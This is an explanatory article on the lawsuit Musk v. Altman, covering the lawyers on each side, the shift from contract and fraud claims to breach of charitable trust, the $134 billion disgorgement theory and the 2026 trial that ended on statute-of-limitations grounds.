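# The lawyers in Musk v. OpenAI and the arguments they made

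## Who the lawyers were and how the suits unfolded

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit over whether OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, abandoned its founding charitable purpose. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it between $38 million and $45 million (accounts differ). He sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit in June, and sued again in federal court in August. That November he added Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, as a defendant. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims that had gone to trial.

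OpenAI's corporate form changed twice during the period in dispute. The founders incorporated it in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a nonprofit, under a certificate that ruled out "the private gain of any person", a phrase that Musk's *Complaint* (2024) in the state case relied on heavily. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and it raised $1 billion from Microsoft, according to *The Overlord's Underdog* (Dotan, 2026), a magazine profile of Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose. Local News Matters' *Before the bell rings* (2026) reports that the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company, Microsoft holds 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The foundation can appoint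 and remove the company's directors.

Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury. The first was breach of charitable trust, a holder's failure to use property for the stated charitable purpose it was given for. The second was unjust enrichment, a claim that the defendant gained a benefit it would be unfair to keep. Musk had donated about $40 million but could ask for as much as $134 billion because he sought disgorgement, an order to give up wrongful gains regardless of how much the claimant lost.

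Microsoft faced one claim, that it aided and abetted the alleged breach of trust. Jay Jurata, one of Microsoft's lawyers, said in an interview for Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that to hold Microsoft liable, the jury had to find that it actually knew of a breach, that it substantially assisted the breach, and that Musk had sued in time.

Musk's standing, meaning his legal right to bring his claims, was open to question because policing charities is usually the job of a state attorney general. The statute of limitations, the law that sets how long a person has to sue, decided the trial. The jury was advisory, meaning that the decision was legally the judge's and she could adopt or reject the jury's findings. Some of the case remains outside the verdict, including OpenAI's counterclaims (claims a defendant brings against the plaintiff in the same case). Musk therefore needed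 permission for an interlocutory appeal, which is an appeal taken while other parts of the case are still undecided.

### The state suit, February to June 2024

Musk's first lawyers came from Irell & Manella, a Los Angeles firm, and were led by the trial lawyer Morgan Chu. On 29 February 2024 they filed five claims in San Francisco Superior Court: breach of contract, promissory estoppel (which can bind someone to a promise they led another person to rely on, even without a contract), breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition, and an accounting.

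The first and main claim was breach of contract. Musk alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015. Under it, their laboratory would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, for the benefit of humanity, and would share its technology openly unless safety weighed against doing so. Irell's lawyers based the agreement on the certificate of incorporation and correspondence rather than a single signed contract. In one message, Altman described technology "owned by the foundation" and Musk answered "Agree on all." The lawyers argued that OpenAI had broken the agreement by keeping the design of its GPT-4 model secret, licensing the model exclusively to Microsoft, and letting Microsoft onto the nonprofit's board. They asked for an order making OpenAI comply.

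OpenAI hired two firms, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz of New York and Morrison Foerster of San Francisco. Their first substantive move was to ask the court to designate the case "complex," which puts one judge in charge of everything and brings closer management. According to Local News Matters, they called the Founding Agreement "a fiction" in that filing and described Musk as a competitor who had left OpenAI when he could not control it. Musk opposed the request. In the view of a commentator interviewed by Gazetteer SF, he wanted to present a simple story of a broken promise, while OpenAI wanted to get into the details.

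OpenAI won that argument on 18 April, and the case went to Judge Ethan Schulman. Musk's lawyers then had him removed. Under a California rule, a party can disqualify an assigned judge by swearing that it believes the judge is prejudiced, without having to prove it. Iian Jablon of Irell made that sworn statement in Musk's *Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman* (2024), filed on 3 May, the last of the fifteen days allowed.

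Meanwhile OpenAI had filed a demurrer, California's form of a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to rule that the plaintiff would lose even if everything in the complaint were true. As Local News Matters described the exchange, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had shown no written, oral or implied contract. Musk's side replied that several documents can together make up a contract, and that whether these documents did was a factual question for later.

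Musk withdrew the case on Tuesday 11 June 2024, the day before the scheduled hearing, so no judge ruled on it. He gave no reason, according to Robins-Early's *Elon Musk abruptly withdraws lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk Withdraws Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2024) reported that he withdrew it "without prejudice", which left him free to file again.

More than a year later, Toberoff explained the withdrawal to Dotan. He said he had just begun advising Musk's legal team and wanted to bring a new and bigger case. A ruling against Musk at the hearing could have hurt that case, so he telephoned to insist on withdrawal: "Pull it now!" This is one participant's account, and it credits him with the decision, but it fits the timing and what he filed eight weeks later. Defeat at the hearing was far from certain, though. A demurrer is usually easy for a plaintiff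 to survive, and even a judge who grants one often lets the plaintiff amend and try again. Toberoff gave up a contract claim that might well have survived so that he could start again without an adverse ruling on the record.

### Musk's lawyers: Toberoff and Molo

Toberoff, who practises from Malibu, was an unusual choice for a fight over corporate structure because he made his name recovering copyrights. After a period of years, American copyright law lets authors and their heirs take back rights they signed away, and Toberoff finds people who are entitled to do so and negotiates or sues for them. He usually works for a share of the proceeds instead of an hourly fee. His clients have included the heirs of Superman's creators and the family of the Marvel artist Jack Kirby. *The Media*, Toberoff & Associates' list of its press coverage, includes a 2021 appeal in which the writer of *Friday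 the 13th* won back his script. Film executives complained to Dotan about Toberoff's negotiating and his habit of asking for a producer's credit. The talent agent Ari Emanuel, who recommended him to Musk, thought working without hourly bills made Toberoff more inventive.

In an earlier case, when Warner Bros. was making a film of *The Dukes of Hazzard*, Toberoff argued that his client still owned part of the underlying rights. He obtained a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct before trial and is granted only if the applicant is likely enough to win. With the release in danger, the studio settled for a reported $17.5 million. In November 2024, Toberoff sought the same kind of order against OpenAI's restructuring, but the judge refused it and the case went to trial.

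Toberoff's firm lists five lawyers on its website, and only two of them, Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, are named on the federal complaint that Musk (2024) filed on 5 August. At early hearings, Toberoff appeared alone or with one associate against more than a dozen opposing lawyers. He seems to have enjoyed being outnumbered. He called Irell's earlier suit "a Goldfish" and his own "a Great White", PYMNTS reported.

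Another firm, MoloLamken, mainly handled the jury trial. Steven Molo, who co-founded the firm in 2009 to focus on trials and appeals, began as a prosecutor in Chicago, then was a senior litigator at Winston & Strawn and a partner at Shearman & Sterling. Tabbara (2026), in *Musk v. Altman*, a survey of the trial lawyers, notes that MoloLamken often faces opponents with far greater resources. The firm was not on the docket in February 2025, when Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* recorded the injunction hearing, but it was a year later.

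An admiring Lawdragon feature on MoloLamken counted seven of the firm's lawyers on the plaintiffs' trial team. Robert Kry handled appellate questions and the numbers. Jennifer Schubert, a former federal prosecutor, worked on trial strategy, and Eric Nitz was the fourth senior partner. The other three were Alex Eynon, Walter Hawes and Sara Tofighbakhsh, and the firm expected each to question witnesses and argue motions. Another partner, Josh Bloom, worked on remedies.

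Toberoff ran the federal case from its filing through the injunction motion and the long fight over evidence. Molo led at trial, where he cross-examined Altman about his honesty and gave the closing argument. Both firms' names are on Musk's *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, filed in April 2026, and Toberoff also took part in the trial. *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 1 May Gonzalez Rogers criticised Toberoff for eliciting "waste of time" testimony about Musk's bid to buy OpenAI, and for being slow to admit his own part in the bid.

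### The lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft

William Savitt and Sarah Eddy of Wachtell led OpenAI's defence. Savitt had represented Twitter in Delaware in 2022, when it sued to hold Musk to his $44 billion agreement to buy the company after he tried to back out. Eddy also worked on that case. Musk completed the purchase at the agreed price before the court ruled on the merits. Eddy is a former federal prosecutor, and both she and Savitt clerked at the US Supreme Court. Wachtell Lipton's *Savitt & Eddy recognized as “Litigators of the Week”* lists sixteen of the firm's lawyers on the OpenAI matter.

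Morrison Foerster supplied local experience. Jordan Eth, one of its lawyers, had clerked for the chief judge of the same federal district, and in 2008 co-led the defence of the technology company JDS Uniphase in a securities trial with $20 billion at issue. Savitt told Litigation Daily that the two firms worked as one team and divided the witnesses and briefs.

Throughout Musk's state suit against OpenAI and the first fifteen months of his federal one, his company X Corp. was also pursuing Wachtell, which was defending OpenAI, over its fee for the Twitter case. X Corp., Twitter's new parent, sued the firm in July 2023 over the $90 million it had charged, Fortune (2023) reported. X Corp. alleged that the total was nearly six times the $15.6 million Wachtell had invoiced by the hour, and that no prior agreement with Twitter provided for the extra "success fee". Wachtell replied that Twitter's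 board had approved it. A San Francisco judge sent the dispute to private arbitration that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Wachtell Fight Over Twitter Legal Bills Sent to Arbitration* (2023). In November 2025 X dropped the suit with prejudice, meaning it cannot sue again on the same claim. X gave no reason, and Wachtell told Scarcella (2025) that there had been no settlement.

Microsoft relied on lawyers at Dechert who knew the company well. Jurata credited "our team", not Dechert as a firm, with representing Microsoft for over 25 years, starting with the private lawsuits that followed the US government's antitrust case of the late 1990s. Russell Cohen led at trial, giving Microsoft's opening and closing arguments and cross-examining Musk. Jurata questioned several of the best-known witnesses, and Nisha Patel handled outside witnesses and arguments over evidence. Cohen said they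 deliberately kept the number of speakers small so that the jury would hear one consistent message.

### The federal case, step by step

- 5 August 2024: Musk sues OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court.
- October 2024: OpenAI moves to dismiss, citing 82 precedents by the count of Fortune (2024).
- November 2024: Musk expands the complaint to 26 claims and adds Microsoft as a defendant. His AI company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, join as plaintiffs.
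- 29 November 2024: Musk asks for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business.
- 30 December 2024: Delaware's attorney general asks to file a brief and tells the court she is reviewing the conversion.
- 4 February 2025: Gonzalez Rogers hears the injunction motion and, Fortune (2025) reported, calls Musk's claim of irreparable harm a "stretch".
- February 2025: Musk and other investors offer $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, and OpenAI refuses.
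- 4 March 2025: The judge denies the injunction but offers an early trial on the core claims.
- April 2025: OpenAI files counterclaims, and California's attorney general declines to join Musk's suit.
- 1 May 2025: The judge dismisses some claims and lets others proceed, including fraud and unjust enrichment.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI says its nonprofit will keep control after all, and Toberoff says the suit will go on.
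- 22 May 2025: Musk files a further amended complaint.
- October 2025: OpenAI and Microsoft seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial, available when no factual dispute needs to be tried.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring with the approval of both attorneys general.
- January 2026: The judge denies OpenAI summary judgment, trims the claims against Microsoft and sends the case to a jury, as Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* records.
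- 24 April 2026: Musk drops his fraud claims with the judge's consent, which Fortune (2026) described as leaving two of the 26.
- 27 April 2026: The court seats nine jurors.
- 28 April 2026: The lawyers make their opening statements, and Musk begins his testimony.
- 14 May 2026: Both sides give closing arguments, with Molo speaking for Musk, as reported in Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer says OpenAI built on 'Sam Altman's version of the truth'* (2026).
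- 18 May 2026: After less than two hours, by the account in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), the jury finds Musk's claims too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopts the finding and dismisses them from the bench.

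## The case Toberoff and Molo made for Musk

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether his lawyers were right about what OpenAI's founders had done. Toberoff and Molo argued that Musk had given money for a specific charitable purpose, a nonprofit laboratory that would develop AI safely and share its work. They said that Altman and Brockman accepted the money on those terms, repeated the terms when Musk began to have doubts, and then moved what the nonprofit had built with the money into companies that could make the two men and Microsoft rich.

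### The terms of the gift

Musk had no gift agreement, and at the February 2025 hearing Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. Toberoff answered that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*). The judge replied that it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake".

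This gap mattered less in a trust case than it would have in a contract case. A charitable trust can arise without a signed contract if a donor gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on that basis. California courts also prefer to treat a gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift, as the judge noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Toberoff could therefore piece together the purpose from OpenAI's founding documents and the founders' emails.

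The certificate of incorporation committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI's launch announcement of December 2015, which Toberoff quoted in the *Verified First Amended Complaint* by Musk and Zilis (2024), described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The following April, Musk wrote that no single company or person should control AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." By January 2026, Musk's claim rested on what the judge called two "fundamental terms" in her summary judgment ruling, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). These were that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. The nonprofit term was stronger, because the words "when applicable" left OpenAI considerable discretion over what to open source.

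Toberoff's best evidence that the founders had accepted the terms was an exchange from September 2017, when Altman and Brockman were pressing for a for-profit structure. Musk told them to leave and start their own company or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed to stay. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk testified that he took such reassurances at face value and went on to donate more than $10 million, according to TechYes' *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. But his lawyers conceded in the same complaint that Musk had "briefly toyed" with using his car company Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow", and OpenAI made Musk's own for-profit plans central to its defence.

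Accounts of how much Musk gave differ. In the November 2024 complaint, Toberoff put the total at more than $44 million in cash by September 2020, including over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017. The judge called "$44+ million" undisputed in March 2025, and O'Brien and Ortutay cited Musk's lawyer for a figure of about $45 million. At trial, Molo told the jury it was about $38 million. OpenAI had announced in 2015 that Musk had committed to giving as much as $1 billion eventually, and in 2023 Musk posted that he had donated $100 million. Savitt pressed him on the amount in cross-examination, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

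### From charity to private gain

Toberoff accepted in the November complaint that a charity could reasonably raise money through a for-profit company, and called the issue "one of degree". But he objected that OpenAI's for-profit companies had taken over nearly everything the charity had.

He set out the steps by date, several of them "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believed them but did not yet have direct proof:

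- January 2018: Altman proposes that OpenAI sell its own cryptocurrency, and Musk rejects the idea.
- February 2018: Altman and Brockman agree between themselves to work out a way to raise money by selling equity. Musk leaves the board the same month.
- March 2018: Altman proposes selling shares with a fixed maximum return.
- September 2018: OpenAI registers the for-profit partnership that it will announce six months later as a "new entity".
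- 2019 and 2020: OpenAI transfers most of the nonprofit's intellectual property to the partnership. Most of the staff move as well.
- September 2020: OpenAI licenses its technology exclusively to Microsoft.

Toberoff illustrated the result with tax figures in which the nonprofit reported revenue of $44,485 for 2022. A year later, OpenAI as a whole was reportedly taking in $1.6 billion. He also listed deals between OpenAI and companies in which Altman allegedly had a stake, including Reddit, the chip company Rain AI and the payments firm Stripe. These allegations supported the claim of private gain better than the tax figures did, because a charity can own a valuable subsidiary and still report little revenue of its own.

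The early dates made the alleged plan look deliberate, but they also helped OpenAI argue that Musk should have sued sooner. At trial, Molo argued that the decisive change came later, when Microsoft made its $10 billion deal with OpenAI. Musk testified that he concluded only around late 2022 that OpenAI was breaking its word.

### From 15 counts to two

Toberoff's first federal complaint, filed for Musk in August 2024, mainly alleged deceit. It opened by calling the case "a textbook tale of altruism versus greed", and described the nonprofit as "the hook for Altman's long con". The first of its 15 counts was promissory fraud, which means making a promise with no intention of keeping it. Others included breach of contract, false advertising and violations of RICO, the federal racketeering law. None was for breach of charitable trust, which later became the main claim at trial.

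That claim appeared in November 2024 as the twentieth of 26. Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024) reports that the complaint had grown from 83 pages to 107. Toberoff gave three reasons for expanding it: OpenAI's full conversion to a for-profit was now under way, OpenAI and Microsoft were extracting promises from investors not to fund rivals such as xAI, and OpenAI's safety practices had got worse. The investor allegation led to a group of antitrust claims. Musk and Zilis also brought derivative claims, which seek money for an organisation instead of for the person suing. The judge dismissed those because neither Musk nor Zilis had standing to sue for OpenAI.

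*Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) still listed 21 counts, including racketeering. In an April 2026 filing, OpenAI (2026) told the court that four claims against its side remained for trial: unjust enrichment, breach of charitable trust, fraud, and constructive fraud. Constructive fraud covers misleading someone in breach of a duty to them, even without intent to deceive.

### Brockman's journal and the fraud claims

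The evidence most damaging to OpenAI came from private notes that Brockman had kept on his computer. Musk's lawyers obtained the notes in discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence. Toberoff called them "Brockman's diary" and told Dotan they were "basically a confessional". In one entry Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1 (billion)?" In another he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon".

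In September 2017, Zilis told Musk by email that Brockman would like to keep the nonprofit structure. In about November, Brockman wrote the entry that mattered most in court. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A b-corp is a kind of for-profit company with social aims.) Gonzalez Rogers cited the email and the entry when she let the fraud claims go to trial.

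Musk's side took the note to show that Brockman understood what a promise would mean and expected that he might break it. But Brockman wrote the note after giving the September reassurance, so it is weaker evidence that he was lying at the time. It can also be read as worry about promising too much. It is better evidence that the founders let Musk keep donating while they considered a conversion they knew he opposed.

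TBPN Digest's *Elon vs. OpenAI* (2026), a podcast summary, reports that Brockman acknowledged it "would be pretty morally bankrupt" to convert to a for-profit without Musk. Musk's lawyers could present that as a sign of a guilty conscience. But Brockman was objecting to leaving Musk out, which suggests that converting with him might have been acceptable, and that fits OpenAI's account of a fight over control.

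Musk's lawyers planned to use Zilis's testimony to corroborate his account of the founders' early commitments, according to Fortune (2026). She had been close to both sides, as a former OpenAI director and the mother of four of Musk's children. The judge therefore allowed questions about her relationship with Musk as relevant to her credibility.

On 24 April 2026, the Friday before jury selection, Musk dropped his claims of fraud and constructive fraud. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports only one explanation, that he wanted to "streamline" the case. The change probably also made the case easier to prove. To win on fraud, Musk's lawyers had to show that Altman and Brockman did not mean their promises when they made them, and the date of Brockman's note made that hard. To prove breach of charitable trust, they could rely on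 what the founders later did with the property, whatever they had intended in 2017.

Giving up the claim probably cost Musk little money. In January he had planned to seek punitive damages, which are added to other awards to punish a defendant, if he won on the intentional wrongs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). But the judge had already indicated in March that she was unlikely to allow them, Bloomberg reported in *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. The claim was, however, the one that best matched what Toberoff had been telling the public. After the January ruling, he had spoken of "knowingly false assurances" and adapted a line from *Macbeth* about false faces and false hearts.

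### How $38 million became $134 billion

C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist at the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group, calculated Musk's damages figure. He multiplied the current value of OpenAI's for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of that business, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk, which he put at 50% to 75%. He based that range partly on Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before Musk left in 2018 and on Musk's nonfinancial contributions, such as recruiting.

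OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in January 2026, and the nonprofit owned about 26%, or $130 billion. Half of that is $65 billion, which roughly accounts for the low end of Wazzan's range for OpenAI, $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion. He added $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion for Microsoft's gains on its investment, for a total of $79 billion to $134 billion.

Musk's lawyers justified asking for thousands of times his donation by comparing him to an early startup investor, whose gains can be "many orders of magnitude greater" than the original stake (Business Recorder, *Musk seeks up to $134 billion from OpenAI, Microsoft in 'wrongful gains'*, 2026). The comparison fits disgorgement, which depends on what the defendant gained. It fits the rest of Musk's case badly, because a donor to charity, unlike an investor, gives up any return. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at Northwestern University,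 told Dotan that if OpenAI had failed its charitable purpose, it had harmed the public, not Musk.

Another problem with the January version of the claim was that Musk asked for the money to be paid to him, although Wazzan said at his deposition that the OpenAI gains he had calculated all belonged to the nonprofit. If Musk had won, at least half of the charity's stake in OpenAI would have gone to him, a donor, in a lawsuit meant to protect the charity.

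On 7 April 2026, three weeks before trial, Toberoff and Molo changed the request. In the amended notice of remedies, Musk promised not to seek anything "directed to benefiting himself personally" and said he would ask the judge for five orders:

- an injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety and open research, with the court able to police future products and deals
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the business
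- the return to the nonprofit of Altman's and Brockman's equity and other personal gains
- the return to the nonprofit of everyone else's improper gains, including Microsoft's
- the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, which the notice described as the most fundamental of the five

Toberoff told the *Wall Street Journal* that Musk "is not seeking a single dollar for himself", and that this had been the essence of the case from the start. That was partly right, because Musk had sought to stop the conversion since November 2024, and his derivative claims that month would have sent money to the nonprofit. But after those claims failed, he asked for the money for himself, and OpenAI quoted his lawyer confirming in March that he wanted the same remedy on all four claims.

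The new request suited a charity case much better and made it harder to portray Musk as suing for profit. But Wazzan's numbers fit the new request poorly, because gains he had attributed to the nonprofit could hardly be returned to it, and he had made no separate calculation for Altman or Brockman. Press reports kept citing $134 billion as the amount at stake through closing arguments, now with the nonprofit as the recipient.

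### The letter, the bid and the press

Toberoff also put pressure on OpenAI outside the lawsuit. In early 2025 he wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, arguing that they had a duty to make sure the charity received fair market value for its assets if OpenAI converted. He told Dotan that neither replied.

He then tried to establish the value by making an offer. On 10 February 2025, Musk, through his lawyers, sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent to buy all its assets for $97.375 billion. (Dotan writes that the letter to the attorneys general was sent in February and the bid a few weeks later, but the court record's date for the bid means the letter to the attorneys general was probably sent earlier.) The buyers included xAI, the investment firm Valor Equity Partners and Emanuel, the agent who had recommended Toberoff to Musk. If OpenAI's leaders planned to pay the nonprofit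 for giving up control, a public offer would make it hard for them to justify a much lower price.

OpenAI refused and later brought a counterclaim calling the offer a sham. Musk had offered to buy OpenAI's assets while asking the court for an injunction to stop them from moving to a for-profit. His lawyers called the bid "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction, but the judge thought it weakened his claim of irreparable harm.

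In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Toberoff had campaigned for a similar outcome, but Savitt told Dotan that "Mr. Musk's fake bid did not factor into the company's plans whatsoever." No public evidence contradicts him. The attorneys general had been reviewing the conversion, and OpenAI later told the court that the final structure, which kept the nonprofit in control, followed substantial negotiations with both of them. They could object to the deal, so they are a more likely cause of the change than Musk's bid, which the board had already turned down.

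Before trial, Musk's lawyers tried to keep evidence about the bid from the jury, but the judge refused (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). Toberoff then brought out testimony about the bid himself. This led the judge to rebuke him on 1 May, and Atkins reported that she told him he "shouldn't throw young lawyers under the bus".

Toberoff told Dotan that he took the case partly because he believed Altman had defrauded a charity and partly because he worried that AI could destroy humanity. He admitted that he had also wanted to be closer to the AI world as the technology spread through Hollywood.

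### Molo before the jury

Molo presented a much simpler case than Toberoff's 26 claims. He began by telling jurors they were there because the defendants "stole a charity", according to Michigan Public's *As trial against OpenAI begins, Elon Musk seeks Sam Altman's ouster*. Musk himself testified that "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

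Early on, Molo had Musk stand up, acknowledged that everyone seemed to have an opinion of him, and reminded the jurors that they had sworn to put theirs aside. He then had to explain why Musk could object to a for-profit company now when he had discussed one himself in 2017. Molo compared the company the founders had discussed to a museum store, which earns money to support the museum. Molo said the $10 billion Microsoft deal ended that arrangement, and OpenAI began operating "for the good of the defendants". This was probably the best answer available to Musk's lawyers, since it let them admit the 2017 talks and still call what followed a breach. It also meant that the jury had to decide when a subsidiary becomes too large or too independent, and no founding document set such a limit.

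Molo also said Musk had worried since college about computers becoming smarter than people, and had helped found OpenAI as a safer alternative to companies driven by profit. To support this, Musk's side called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The judge let Russell testify about AI's risks in general but excluded his opinion that they could become catastrophic. Molo protested that it was "more than a little ironic" to keep accepted risks from the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Testimony about AI's risks could explain why Musk wanted a charity, but it had little bearing on whether he had attached conditions to his gifts.

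Molo spent much of the trial on Altman's honesty. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Nears an Ego-Driven End* (2026), Musk's side relied on former OpenAI insiders connected with the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. When Altman testified on 12 May, Molo made him defend himself against one example after another of people who had questioned his trustworthiness. Lawdragon called the exchange one of the most discussed moments of the trial.

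He returned to the theme in his closing argument two days later. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told jurors the defendants "cannot win" if they did not believe Altman. He also responded to OpenAI's argument that its nonprofit was now one of the richest in the world. He said the foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mostly made grants instead of doing AI research. He argued that its wealth was no excuse either, just as someone who steals $1 million from a bank cannot defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind.

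The bank analogy was a good reply on breach, but only if the jury already accepted that the money belonged to a trust. The argument about Altman could not win the case on its own. Musk had the burden of proof, and jurors who disbelieved everything Altman said could still conclude that Musk's donations came without conditions, or that he had waited too long to sue.

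## The case made for OpenAI and for Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft both argued that Musk had sued too late, but otherwise their defences differed. Savitt and Eddy, for OpenAI, had to account for what Altman and Brockman had done since 2015, so they contested Musk's version of that history and attacked his motives for suing. Microsoft first invested after Musk had left OpenAI's board, and its lawyers, Cohen and Jurata, tried to keep it out of the founders' dispute.

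### Whether Musk's gifts carried conditions

In her closing argument, Eddy said there was no evidence that Musk had restricted his donations or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit. According to Bloomberg, she said Musk was claiming that his donations came with "specific strings attached" and that these gave him "perpetual rights over OpenAI". *The OpenAI Defense*, LawFuel's trade-press profile of the Wachtell lawyers, quotes her conclusion that he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce".

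Her argument separated OpenAI's purpose from its corporate form. In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accepted that its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all humanity", and treated the nonprofit structure as one way of pursuing it. On this view, if Musk gave money for the mission, OpenAI could add a for-profit company that served the mission without misusing his gift. OpenAI said it had spent his $38 million "exactly as intended", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

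OpenAI's lawyers had emails that helped their case on open source. In June 2015 Musk agreed with Altman to keep discussing which work to release. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share science". Musk agreed within weeks of the launch and before he had given most of his money, so it is hard to believe that he gave on condition that OpenAI publish everything.

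The nonprofit promise was harder to rebut, because Altman had told Musk in September 2017 that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Eddy answered that Musk had asked for a firmer commitment and never got it. Musk wanted his co-founders to stay for two years and not to recruit OpenAI's employees if they left after that. Local News Matters (2026) reports that Eddy questioned Zilis about evidence that Brockman and Sutskever never agreed. Zilis conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid setting up a for-profit subsidiary. Savitt later told Litigation Daily that only Musk testified to false promises in 2017 and 2018, and that every other witness on the point, including those Musk had called, contradicted him.

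This was a good answer to the claim that Musk had extracted a promise, but it was weaker against the certificate of incorporation, which prohibited private gain regardless of what Musk had asked for or what his co-founders had told him.

### Why donations were not enough

Savitt told jurors that Musk's contributions were only "enough to keep the lights on", according to Piedmont Exedra. He argued that OpenAI needed the for-profit company it created in 2019 to buy computing power and pay top scientists. Without that computing power and those scientists, he argued, OpenAI could not compete with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk wanted 'keys to kingdom,' OpenAI lawyer says at trial* (2026).

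OpenAI had set out the figures in its counterclaims. While building a program to play the video game Dota, its researchers found that performance kept improving as they added computing power, and they realised that reaching AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, and GPT-4 took 67 times as much as GPT-3. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever estimated that they would need $10 billion to develop AGI, and Musk's gifts were a tiny fraction of that.

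Any profit above the 2019 cap on investors' returns went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The company also had to pursue the nonprofit's mission. In his comparison with a museum store, Molo accepted that a charity could own a business of this general kind, so OpenAI was in a strong position to defend its decision to create one.

GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the 2025 restructuring removed the limits on Microsoft's returns. The need for capital is a weaker justification for that restructuring. OpenAI said it made the change because rivals could offer investors and staff ordinary shares. Some of its recent investors had insisted on terms that let them avoid further funding or take their money back with interest if OpenAI did not simplify its structure. These pressures explain why OpenAI wanted to offer investors more, but they don't settle how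 much a charity could properly give up to get their money.

### Musk's own plans for a for-profit company

Savitt and Eddy's strongest evidence against Musk came from his own emails. Around OpenAI's founding in 2015, he wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with a charity beside it. In mid-2017 he wrote that the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now". When OpenAI's Dota program beat one of the world's best players that August, he called the win the "triggering event" for the next step.

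According to OpenAI, all four founders then wanted a for-profit company but disagreed about who would control it. Musk demanded to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and of the board, at least at first. He told Brockman and Sutskever that he needed the largest share because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. On 15 September 2017 his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Sutskever objected by email to any structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Altman testified that Musk also wanted his control to pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

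OpenAI's lawyers used this sequence to offer another reading of the nonprofit ultimatum of September 2017, which Toberoff had treated as the condition on Musk's later gifts. They placed it straight after the others had refused Musk control, and presented it as the reaction of someone who had lost a negotiation. Musk could have lost the negotiation and then made his funding conditional, and Altman's reply would still have encouraged him to keep giving. But in late 2017 and again in early 2018 Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, which he called "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and a donor who thought nonprofit status essential would hardly have suggested that.

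Musk also had notice of the company that OpenAI created in 2019. He declined an offer of shares in it. On the day the company was announced, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it, but OpenAI alleged that he raised no objection.

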